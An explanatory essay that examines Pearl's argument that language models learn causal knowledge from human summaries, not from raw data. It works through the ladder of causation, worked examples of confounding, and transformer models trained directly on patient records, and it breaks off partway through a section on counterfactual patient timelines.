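# Do language models learn about the world from data or from human summaries of it?

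## The claim that language models learn from human summaries

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it first to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, on tasks and feedback. People ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on such models, about medicine, economics and physics, and many of their questions are about what causes what. Researchers disagree about where the answers come from. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds that language models summarise what people have found out and written about how the world works, rather than finding it out themselves.

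Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for Bayesian networks, a method that lets machines reason with probabilities. He has since worked mainly on a mathematics of cause and effect. His favourite illustration of the argument comes from medicine. When the podcaster Sam Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, asked him why more data and computing power would not be enough, Pearl pointed to hospital records of which treatments patients had and what happened to them. He said that language models are given doctors' interpretations of these records rather than the records themselves, and that the doctors already had a picture of the disease and how it behaves.

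He made the claim more fully in *Turing Award Winner*, an undated interview with The Peterman Pod. He said that language models work on "data interpreted already by physicians and interpreters and reviewers", which reached the Internet as articles, and that they do not look at samples of patients who smoke and patients who do not.

### How training works

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Consider the line "The patient was on warfarin, so the surgeon worried about", where the next word in the original is "bleeding". Suppose the network gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have made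 the penalty smaller. Once the network gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is down to about 0.1. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, and its whole aim is to make the average of one quantity small:

−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The example sentence illustrates Pearl's point. That formula has no terms for patients, drugs or blood. But the sentence contains a causal claim, expressed by the word "so", and a network that predicts such sentences well has learned something that pharmacologists established by quite different methods.

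Developers then train the model further, using sample answers written by people, people's ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The checkable tasks don't fit Pearl's picture well. Code passes or fails regardless of what anyone has written about it, so the feedback comes mostly from an outcome rather than from someone's account of one.

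### Raw data and human summaries

Raw data are measurements or event records, such as a sodium level, a prescription or a date of death, before anyone has written an account of what they mean. A human summary is a written account, such as a trial report, a textbook chapter or a treatment guideline, in which a person has interpreted data.

Most medical documents fall somewhere between raw data and human summary. For a patient with pneumonia, the laboratory's machine prints a white-cell count, which is about as raw as hospital data get, though the number exists only because a doctor suspected an infection and ordered the test. The admission note mixes measurement with inference: a temperature of 39.2, crackles at the base of the right lung, "likely pneumonia, start antibiotics". The billing code for pneumonia looks like data in a table, but it records a conclusion. A trial report is further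 removed from the patient. Guidelines are further still, because the people who write them work mostly from trial reports and may never see the patients.

Text on the Internet also ranges from raw data to human summaries. Much of it is explanation and opinion, but it includes weather logs, football results, chess games written out move by move, and the printed output of computer programs. Patient records are largely missing because they are confidential, not because a network couldn't process them.

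### How Pearl's position moved

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation: what to expect on seeing something, what would happen if one did something, and what would have happened had things gone otherwise. By his rule, answering a question on one level takes information from that level or a higher one. He placed the machine learning of the time on the first and lowest level. He argued that a system that optimises some property of its data, with "no reference to the world outside the data", stays on that level however sophisticated its training is.

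Pearl was blunter in the press. He told Quanta Magazine, in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), that deep learning was "stuck there on the level of associations" and amounted to curve fitting. In the Wall Street Journal, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs could not tell whether the rooster's crow makes the sun rise or the other way around.

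This verdict rested on the rule about levels and on a description of the input. Pearl's paper describes learning machines as tuning themselves to a stream of sensory inputs. In *The Book of Why*, their popular account of causal reasoning, Pearl and Mackenzie described the input as raw data and made the verdict conditional on it. They wrote that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions so long as they have only bottom-level data and no causal model. Describing the input as raw data was fair for a program that labels photographs as cats or tigers, but not for one that learns from textbooks.

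ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The following year, Pearl's co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether the verdict still stood, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine. Pearl said it had changed, because the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, since he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information.

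Pearl's evidence was a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if rifleman 1 had held his fire? Answering requires reasoning backwards from the death to the signal, then forwards to rifleman 2, who would have fired anyway, so the prisoner would still be dead. ChatGPT first digressed about the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it hedged, saying that the prisoner could still have died if rifleman 2 had acted on the same signal. Its final answer, which Pearl graded an A+, gave the correct conclusion, the reason for it, and the philosophers' name for such cases, overdetermination.

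Pearl added that a deep-learning system trained on data from actual firing squads could not even have understood the question. A table of a thousand occasions shows why such data would not have helped. Each row records whether there was a signal, whether rifleman 1 shot, whether rifleman 2 shot, and whether the prisoner died. Disciplined soldiers fire on every signal and never without one, so each row is either all "yes" or all "no". The table fits the hypothesis that either man's bullet would kill, but it also fits the hypothesis that only rifleman 1 can shoot straight, in which case the prisoner would have lived if rifleman 1 had not fired. Another million rows of the same kind would not separate the two hypotheses, but one English sentence saying that any single shot is enough to kill would.

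The episode is weak evidence about language models, though. The A+ answer opens by referring to "the additional information" and restates the rules that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot suffices, so ChatGPT had been given the causal structure and needed only to apply it. The puzzle had also been in print for more than two decades. Either recall or deduction would explain the result. Pearl leans towards recall. In causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an undated interview on the software company's site, he called the response a cookbook answer out of philosophy papers. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, would need prompting from scratch. That prediction can be tested, but he gave no result for it.

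Pearl had changed his wording again by the time he spoke to The Peterman Pod. He said that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their input already contains information from the higher levels, coloured by the opinions of whoever wrote it. In 2023 he had said that the restriction no longer held, whereas here he says that it holds and the models comply with it. The two statements are less opposed than they sound, because the 2018 rule was always about what information is available, and a medical article supplies information about interventions in a way that a table of patients does not. A commenter under *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 interview, made much the same observation, that Pearl had kept his framework and reinterpreted the input to fit it.

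Wu and Yu (2025) argue in a Chinese journal that models of GPT-4's class disproved Pearl's critique of AI, although his theory of causal models keeps its value. This seems about right. Pearl's ladder of causation still holds as mathematics, but his 2018 account of what learning machines could answer is outdated. In January of that year he gave "What if we ban cigarettes" as an example of a question that no learning machine in operation could answer, and chatbots now routinely answer questions like it.

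This defense of the ladder makes the argument harder to test. Whenever a chatbot answers a causal question correctly, a defender can reply that the answer, or the material needed to work it out, was somewhere in the training text. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot can therefore hardly count against the argument, and a real test has to control what information the system receives. Pearl accepts this and proposes giving a system raw data and experiments to run, while withholding the articles.

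### Stored answers and derived answers

The answer depends heavily on what "summary" means. Pearl described a language model to The Peterman Pod as an average of all the judgments people have put on the Internet. Such a summary might be little more than a vast list of questions with their usual answers, or it might be something more compact from which answers can be worked out on demand. The compact kind is usually called a world model, which is an internal representation of the state or workings of whatever the data are about that a system uses to produce its output.

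Pearl and Mackenzie have a plain example in a tribe planning a mammoth hunt. The hunters carry in their heads a rough picture of what affects success, including the size of the party and the weather. Someone proposes taking nine people in place of eight. Nobody needs to have seen a nine-person hunt in this weather, and nobody rethinks the whole plan. They change one item in the picture and judge the chances again. A tribe with only a list of past hunts and their outcomes would be stuck as soon as it faced a combination missing from the list. (The phrase has another current use, reported in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), for a class of AI systems that some developers are pursuing because they see too many limits in language models.)

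Pearl thinks a machine could not fake its way through causal questions with a list of stored answers, because the number of possible questions grows so fast with the number of variables that the list would need an impossible amount of memory. This is why he has said that faking intelligence amounts to having it. He thinks language models avoid this problem because they "steal from the Internet". But the same argument applies to them, since a model that answered a wide enough range of new causal questions could not be using a list either, however much it had taken from the Internet.

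### Three claims in one argument

The hospital example mixes a factual claim, a mathematical claim and a prediction. Each needs different evidence, and any of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

The factual claim that language models learn from human summaries is mostly right about the text they learn to predict, except for the logs, tables and game records mentioned above. It is a poor description of their later training on checkable tasks. Pearl partly concedes this. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, does give a machine data on interventions, and he placed it at "level one and three-fourths". The claim also describes current practice, and a developer with access to hospital records could make it false by training a model on them.

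In StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a machine-made transcript of his conversation with Pearl, Harris asks whether one couldn't put the data itself in as well. Pearl then turns to the mathematical claim that correlations alone do not yield causes. He had put it more carefully to Wasserstein (2018), in *Judea Pearl*, where he said that no causal conclusion is possible without causal assumptions or experiments to support it. This limit applies to people as well as machines, whatever they learn from. Pearl said in the Peterman interview that language models faced with raw data will be "in the same difficulty as you are". The limit therefore cannot by itself show that language models are worse off than physicians.

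Even if the argument's factual and mathematical claims are both true, they do not imply its prediction that language models will discover only what their sources had already worked out. This prediction is what people usually take from the argument. In the same interview, Pearl asked whether a language model could be an automated scientist, and said he thinks today's models cannot, without access to the Internet's articles. But a physician who has read the literature can apply its assumptions to a new set of records and learn things that nobody has yet published. The ladder does not rule out a language model doing the same, and experiments would give it direct information about interventions. Pearl began his answer with "Sure" when his interviewer asked whether a fleet of robots that run random experiments and feed the results back into a language model could provide some of what is missing.

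So the prediction also needs the premise that a language model cannot apply the causal knowledge in its training text to new material, because it has no world model. Pearl asserted something close to this about ChatGPT in 2023. But he also says that no one has yet worked out how these models summarise human knowledge, and if that is so, it is hard to see how he can be confident about what the summary lacks.

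## What observational records can and cannot show about causes

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) stated precisely and proved Pearl's claim that correlations alone do not yield causes. They describe a system of causes as a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables on the list and from background factors outside it, which differ from case to case. Observational data record what happens when the rules run without interference. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value, such as "everyone takes the drug", and leaves the other rules unchanged.

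### The three levels in symbols

The first level of Pearl's ladder of causation is P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happened to take a certain value. The second is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone set X to that value in every case. The third is P(Y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have occurred if X had been x, in a case where X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

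Bareinboim and colleagues invented a population in which one drug looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

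The drug looks excellent in the records, because 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if a health official made everyone take it, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody took it. The third level concerns what would have happened to particular patients. Of those who didn't take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. Of those who didn't take it and survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it. So although the drug does harm on average, it was mostly reaching the right people.

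A counterfactual question differs from a question about an intervention because we already know the outcome and can use it to learn about the person. On The Peterman Pod, Pearl gave the example of an 80-year-old man who smokes five packs a day and is still alert. The counterfactual question is whether he would be as alert if he had never smoked. His survival is evidence about his metabolism that nobody had when he started smoking.

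### Why different causes can leave the same records

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that for almost any causal system, there is another that gives identical answers to every question on one level but different answers to some questions on the level above. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The few exceptions are all between the second and third levels. One is a system in which Y simply copies X, so experiments determine the counterfactuals too.

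A small case adapted from their paper shows why. Imagine four equally common kinds of patient.

| Kind | Takes the drug if left alone | What happens | What would happen if made to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | dies | dies |
| B | yes | lives | lives |
| C | no | dies | lives |
| D | no | lives | lives |

The records contain only the second and third columns. Half of the patients who take the drug survive, and so do half of those who don't, so the drug looks useless. But giving it to everyone would raise survival from 50% to 75%, because it would save the C patients. If the last entry for C were "dies" instead of "lives", the drug really would be useless, but the records would be the same, because no C patient ever takes the drug.

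*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves a general limit on what records can show about sequences of treatments. If some patients did not receive a given sequence, the records are consistent with more than one account of what would have happened to them if they had.

A trial that gave the drug to people of all four kinds would distinguish the two worlds, but a trial can't always show what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug. Suppose half the patients survive with the drug and half survive without it. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without the drug in the second. The trial's results fit both explanations because no patient can be in both arms.

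The case of the C patients may seem contrived, because it requires that the people the drug would save are the ones who never take it. An analyst could reasonably dismiss it as too much of a coincidence, but only by bringing in an assumption from outside the records. In other cases, neither explanation is far-fetched.

### One table and two opposite recommendations

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill.

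| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Patients on the drug died more often overall but less often within each row. The obvious explanation is that doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. If so, severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

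To remove its influence, one works out the death rate separately for severe and mild patients and averages the two according to how common each is in the whole population. This is the adjustment formula, where z runs over the values of the confounder:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

With the drug, the formula gives a death rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. Without it, the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The drug prevents between seven and eight deaths per hundred patients, so the hospital should use it.

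The same numbers could come from a different situation, in which "severe" in the first column marks a dangerous complication that the drug can cause, rather than how ill patients were on arrival. In this case, nothing about the patients influenced who got the drug. Of the 500 who took it, 400 developed the complication, compared with 100 of the 500 who didn't take it. The overall comparison now correctly shows that the drug raises deaths from 16% to 25%, so the hospital should stop using it. Adjusting for the complication would hide the main way the drug kills.

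Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that, for the same figures, the combined table can be the right one to use in one context and the separated table in another. He also explains that the reversal feels impossible because an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Under the first reading, the rows must give the right answer, because a drug cannot change how ill people were before they took it. Under the second reading, the drug moves people from one row to the other, so the results within the rows no longer guarantee the same result overall.

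Pearl shows that analysts also cannot rely on the rule of adjusting for everything recorded before treatment and nothing recorded after it. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient arrived by ambulance. People who live far away often do, and they also get the drug more often because their local clinics stock it. People with an undetected heart problem also tend to come by ambulance, and they die more often. Patients who took the drug have no more heart trouble overall than those who didn't, but among ambulance arrivals they have less, because someone who lives nearby and still needed an ambulance probably had something seriously wrong. Adjusting for ambulance arrival would therefore create a bias, even though patients arrived before the hospital did anything.

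Controlling for more variables does not reliably bring an analyst closer to the truth. In an example from Pearl, students who smoke get higher grades than students who don't. Among students of the same age, smokers get lower grades, but among students of the same age and parental income, they get higher grades again. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, so choosing among them requires knowing which variables affect which.

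### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors encountered this problem on a large scale with hormone therapy after menopause. Annual prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. Over that period, observational studies were reporting large reductions in heart disease among users. In a 1998 pooled analysis, women taking combined estrogen and progestin had an estimated 0.66 times the heart disease risk of other women.

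One of the largest such studies, *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000), tracked 70,533 American nurses for up to 20 years. Current users' risk of a heart attack or coronary death was 0.54 times that of women of the same age who had never used hormones. The users were also leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for this and for other risk factors, including diabetes and high blood pressure, raised the figure to 0.61. Further adjustment for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. That small change does not rule out the influence of other differences between the groups, because adjustment can only account for differences that somebody measured.

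The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years, because the breast cancer results had crossed a preset limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Coronary disease was 1.29 times as frequent in the hormone group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. That came to about seven extra cases per 10,000 women per year. Doctors who relied on the earlier studies would have expected about a third fewer cases in the hormone group.

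The observational studies and the trials may have disagreed partly because healthier women chose hormones, which is the usual explanation. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* gives a different one. In the trials, the extra heart attacks came mostly in the first years of use, and the risk then fell. The observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed through the dangerous period unharmed. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in the nurses' study, which updated hormone use only every two years and so could show little about the first months. When analysts later sorted women in the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study by how long they had been on hormones, the results for coronary disease agreed with the trial's.

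The hormone case is therefore a poor argument for distrusting all observational data. Analysts got roughly the right answer from those data once they considered when each woman had started treatment, but they had no reason to do so until the trial. The trial's result was also narrower than the headlines suggested, since the figure of 1.29 is the effect of one hormone combination in one population. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that most participants began treatment long after menopause, and that women in a separate arm who took estrogen alone had no significant increase in coronary disease.

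Randomized and observational studies don't usually disagree this starkly. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites systematic reviews that found generally good agreement between the two, but it adds that in one comparison 62% of the results for the same topic differed by more than half in the estimated size of the effect. Observational records can therefore often help a doctor judge whether a treatment works, but they are less reliable for judging how well it works.

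### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Researchers met the same difficulty in the 1990s when they trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the work. A neural network predicted best, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. But another program, which produced rules that people could read, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

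Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The researchers rejected the neural network despite its accuracy, because it might have learned the same pattern, or something worse, in a form that nobody could inspect. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable kind of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again, but this time they could see it and correct it by hand.

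The prediction that asthma patients are less likely to die was correct as long as doctors kept treating them as before. But the hospital wanted to use it to decide whom to send home, and sending asthma patients home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. The program had estimated P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)). A more accurate program would have learned the asthma pattern more precisely, which would not have helped estimate the effect of sending patients home.

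Hospital records contain many traces of staff decisions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that separating a patient's physiology from the process of care can be impossible, even before considering interventions. In the setting it analyses, the records do not determine how the underlying biology is associated with the outcome, so they cannot determine the biology's causal effect either.

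### What has to be added to the data

Randomisation is the most dependable remedy. If a coin decides who gets the drug, nothing about the patients, such as severity or income, can influence who gets it. In the ladder's terms, the coin replaces the rule that normally fixes the treatment, so P(Y | X) within the trial equals P(Y | do(X)). Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference*, remarks that farmers never cared about randomised plots, only about the yield if they fertilised the whole field. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher persuaded his profession, by intuition and without a proof, that random plots would reveal that yield.

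Sometimes circumstances affect who gets a treatment much as a coin toss would, and researchers call this a natural experiment. Suppose a hospital runs short of a drug in some weeks for reasons unconnected with its patients. In normal weeks, 80% of patients get the drug and 18% die. In shortage weeks, 20% get it and 24% die. Treating 60 more patients in every hundred went with six fewer deaths, or one death prevented for every ten extra patients treated. This calculation compares normal weeks with shortage weeks, rather than treated with untreated patients, so it doesn't matter that doctors choose whom to treat. However, the shortage must affect deaths only through this drug. If antibiotics ran short in the same weeks, the answer is wrong, and the death counts alone may not show it. The calculation also assumes that the shortage never caused anyone to get the drug, and the result applies only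 to patients whose treatment depended on the supply.

The economist Philip Wright worked out the method of instrumental variables in 1928. David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on natural experiments. Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, welcomed the prize but objected that Angrist and Imbens avoid drawing causal graphs, which he thinks leaves their assumptions hard to examine.

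A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An analyst can use the graph to check whether the adjustment formula applies. In the simplest version of the test, the variable to adjust for must not be an effect of the treatment, and it must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Severity on arrival passes this test in the first reading of the drug table, but the complication fails it in the second. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for turning expressions with do(X) into expressions without it, covers harder graphs. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if an analyst cannot use them to derive an effect from observational data and a given graph, no other method will work without further assumptions.

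Such failures are common when some confounders are unmeasured. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed two systems with the same graph and the same observational data, each with a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome. Forcing the treatment on everyone produces the outcome with probability 5/8 in one system and 1/4 in the other, so even an analyst who had drawn the graph correctly could not determine the treatment's effect from the observational data.

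Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the causal graph from data by looking for variables that are independent of each other, or that become independent once a third variable is held fixed. These patterns don't always determine the direction of causation. Suppose the first of three lamps in a row is lit half the time, and each of the others copies the lamp before it with a 10% error rate. The first and third lamps agree 82% of the time, but are independent of each other when the middle lamp is lit. The same pattern appears if the copying runs from right to left, or if the middle lamp drives both of its neighbours, so a film of the lamps could not show which is happening. Switching the first lamp on by hand would show whether the copying runs from left to right, because the third lamp would then light up 82% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

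If instead the outer lamps were independent and both affected the middle one, they would be unrelated overall but related among observations where the middle lamp was in the same state. Discovery algorithms can detect this pattern, so they can rule out some graphs and return a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. Sometimes the class is small enough to be useful. It is useless for the drug table, because all three variables depend on one another however we divide the data, and both interpretations remain possible.

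The algorithms also need an assumption, called faithfulness, that independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection and not two influences that happen to cancel. The world in which the drug would save the C patients violates this assumption. An algorithm given those records would find no relation between drug and survival and would wrongly leave out the arrow between them. More generally, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a set of systems that is negligible in a precise topological sense, and that assumptions strong enough to support such inference cannot be verified statistically.

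### What the theorem applies to

None of this depends on Pearl's notation. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) compares his graphs with two other formal approaches and starts from the premise that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those needed for association. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt parts of the ladder. Philip Dawid, for example, has questioned whether counterfactuals about individuals mean anything. That dispute concerns the third level and doesn't affect the distinction between seeing and doing.

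The theorem concerns what a kind of data contains, so the limit applies to physicians as much as to machines. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more computation nor more data of the same kind overcomes this limit. The theorem implies nothing about neural networks in particular, since its proof does not involve their size or design.

The theorem also doesn't specify where the missing assumptions come from. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of their field consists of showing how little one has to add to the data. For the drug table, one sentence is enough: "doctors recorded severity before they prescribed anything, and nothing else influenced their choice". A learner could get that sentence from a colleague or a textbook, and the calculation would be the same.

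Pearl's hospital example conflates the distinction between raw data and human summaries with the one between observing and intervening. Hospital records are mostly both raw and observational, but raw data can also come from an intervention. The patient-by-patient file from the Women's Health Initiative is as raw as any hospital database, and a reader can get the average effect of the hormones from it by comparing two groups, knowing only that the assignment was random.

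## Models trained directly on patient records

Sam Harris asked Pearl why the hospital data couldn't be put in as well. Several research groups have taken the transformer, the kind of network that chatbots use, and trained it on coded patient records instead of prose. The training data contains no textbooks or trial reports, so these models' successes and failures indicate what a language model could have learned from the data that Pearl says it lacks.

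### Turning a hospital chart into tokens

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained a model of this kind on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. Each hospital stay becomes one sequence of tokens. It starts with the patient's sex, race, ethnicity, age band and year of admission, then lists earlier diagnoses, and then gives the measurements, test results and orders that staff recorded, in chronological order. The researchers split the standard code for each diagnosis or drug into up to three tokens, so that related diseases share some tokens, as do related drugs. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile its value falls in. Other tokens mark the time between events, in seven ranges from "1 to 5 minutes" to "12 hours or more".

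If a patient has a potassium level of 6.3, which is dangerously high, and a doctor orders insulin 70 minutes later, the sequence would be "potassium, top tenth, 1 to 4 hours, insulin."

Training then works as it does for prose, with a vocabulary of 4,986 tokens. TWICE ranks the correct next token first 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple table of which token usually follows which. Much of a chart's predictability comes from the ward's routine, since TWICE is best at predicting bedside measurements (93%) and laboratory tests (91%), which staff repeat on a schedule. It is worst at predicting drug orders (20%).

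To make a forecast, the researchers give the model a patient's record so far. A program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the record, and repeats this until the simulated patient dies or leaves the hospital. They run 50 such futures for each patient. If the patient goes on a ventilator within a day in 6 of the 50, the forecast risk is 12%. (Futures that reach a length limit before settling the question don't count.)

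Lyu and colleagues compared these forecasts with those of 144 conventional models trained specifically on the 19 outcomes, such as death, low blood pressure and kidney injury. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, TWICE averaged 0.836 and the best conventional model 0.834, although nobody had trained TWICE on any of the 19 questions.

### Forecasting disease over decades

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, applied the same idea to lifelong medical histories. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million British volunteers. Each person's record lists their diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model has 2.2 million adjustable numbers, far fewer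 than a chatbot.

Delphi-2M predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be, whereas an ordinary language model doesn't need to predict the time until the next word. Delphi-2M does both by predicting a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. Suppose that for one person these rates add up to 0.002, or one event every 500 days on average, and that type 2 diabetes contributes 0.0001. To simulate the next event, the model draws a random waiting time with an average of 500 days, then picks diabetes as the event with a probability of 0.0001/0.002, or 5%.

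Delphi-2M scored 0.76 on average at distinguishing people who would get a disease from people of the same age and sex who would not, and 0.70 when the diagnosis was ten years away. When the researchers tested it on 1.93 million Danes without retraining, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data. Its forecasts for individuals are very uncertain. In the first year of simulation it got 17% of diagnoses right, compared with 12 to 13% for forecasts based only on age and sex. A single blood marker that doctors already use predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

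Delphi-2M's training did not specify which diseases are related, but the vectors it uses to represent them cluster by branch of medicine, and those for the two main types of diabetes lie near those for the eye and nerve damage that diabetes causes. A network can evidently learn a good deal about disease without being trained on anyone's account of it. But the distance between two vectors doesn't show which disease, if either, causes the other. Shmatko and colleagues found that a diagnosis of either disease in a pair often raised the predicted rate of the other by a similar amount. They warn against treating these influences as causes that a doctor could act on.

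Delphi-2M's input is also not fully raw, because it consists mostly of diagnoses, which are doctors' conclusions. TWICE takes in blood pressures and laboratory values, so it is closer to what Pearl had in mind.

The biases that Shmatko and colleagues found come from how UK Biobank collected its data. Hospital records were missing for some participants and periods. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, so the disease rarely appears in the data of people whose hospital records are missing. Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Some of that gap is real, because people who go to hospital are sicker, but some of it only reflects the missing records. A second bias comes from recruitment. Volunteers had to be alive to join, between the ages of about 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment.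 Mortality then jumps, and an analysis may wrongly attribute the jump to whatever staff recorded on the day a person joined.

### More patients and larger models

Many failures of machine learning have disappeared with more data and larger networks. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on patient records also improve this way. The lead authors work at Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals. The team had data on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients, and trained three models, called Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers. Prediction error fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power grew, and lower error consistently went with better forecasts.

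On 78 tasks, including predicting the risk of a stroke within three years and the number of hospital visits in the next year, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each task. But for patients with high cholesterol, even the largest Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting every diagnosis tested, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*. They trained two small networks on the records of 8,916 patients with HIV and 3,910 with dangerously low blood pressure, and had the networks continue each patient's record. The networks reproduced the distribution of each variable but not the relations between variables. A model with this fault might generate the right number of patients with low blood pressure and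 the right number on drugs to raise it, without making the patients with low blood pressure more likely to be on the drugs.

This is probably due more to small models and small datasets than to the method. Kuo and colleagues' transformer had two layers, whereas TWICE has twelve and learned from far more patients. In TWICE's simulated days, the error in how often pairs of events occurred together was at most 1.13 times what chance alone would produce.

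Even crude programs can produce realistic totals. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) compared its record-trained model with two such programs, one that drew events at random in their overall proportions and one that chose each event based only on the one before it. The crude programs generally did as well as the model or better on measures of overall realism, because they copied the statistics of the data directly. A better test is whether a simulation fits the particular patient. On a scale from 0 to 1, a day that TWICE simulated for a patient overlapped by 0.53 with the events of that patient's real next day, compared with 0.28 for a day it simulated for someone else.

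Forecasts this good show that a transformer can learn from patient records. But they estimate what will happen if doctors carry on as usual, which is a question on the first level of Pearl's ladder, and the smooth curve in the Comet study shows progress only on that level.

### Editing a patient's record

Some researchers hope to reach the higher levels by changing the record and running the simulation again. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 146 million adjustable numbers on the records of 340,659 University of Tokyo Hospital patients up to the end of 2022. They then took 195 admissions for COVID-19 from 2023 and changed one item at a time, making the patient up to 15 years older or raising the level of C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) or creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the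 blood when the kidneys fail). For each altered record, they simulated the next seven days 256 times.

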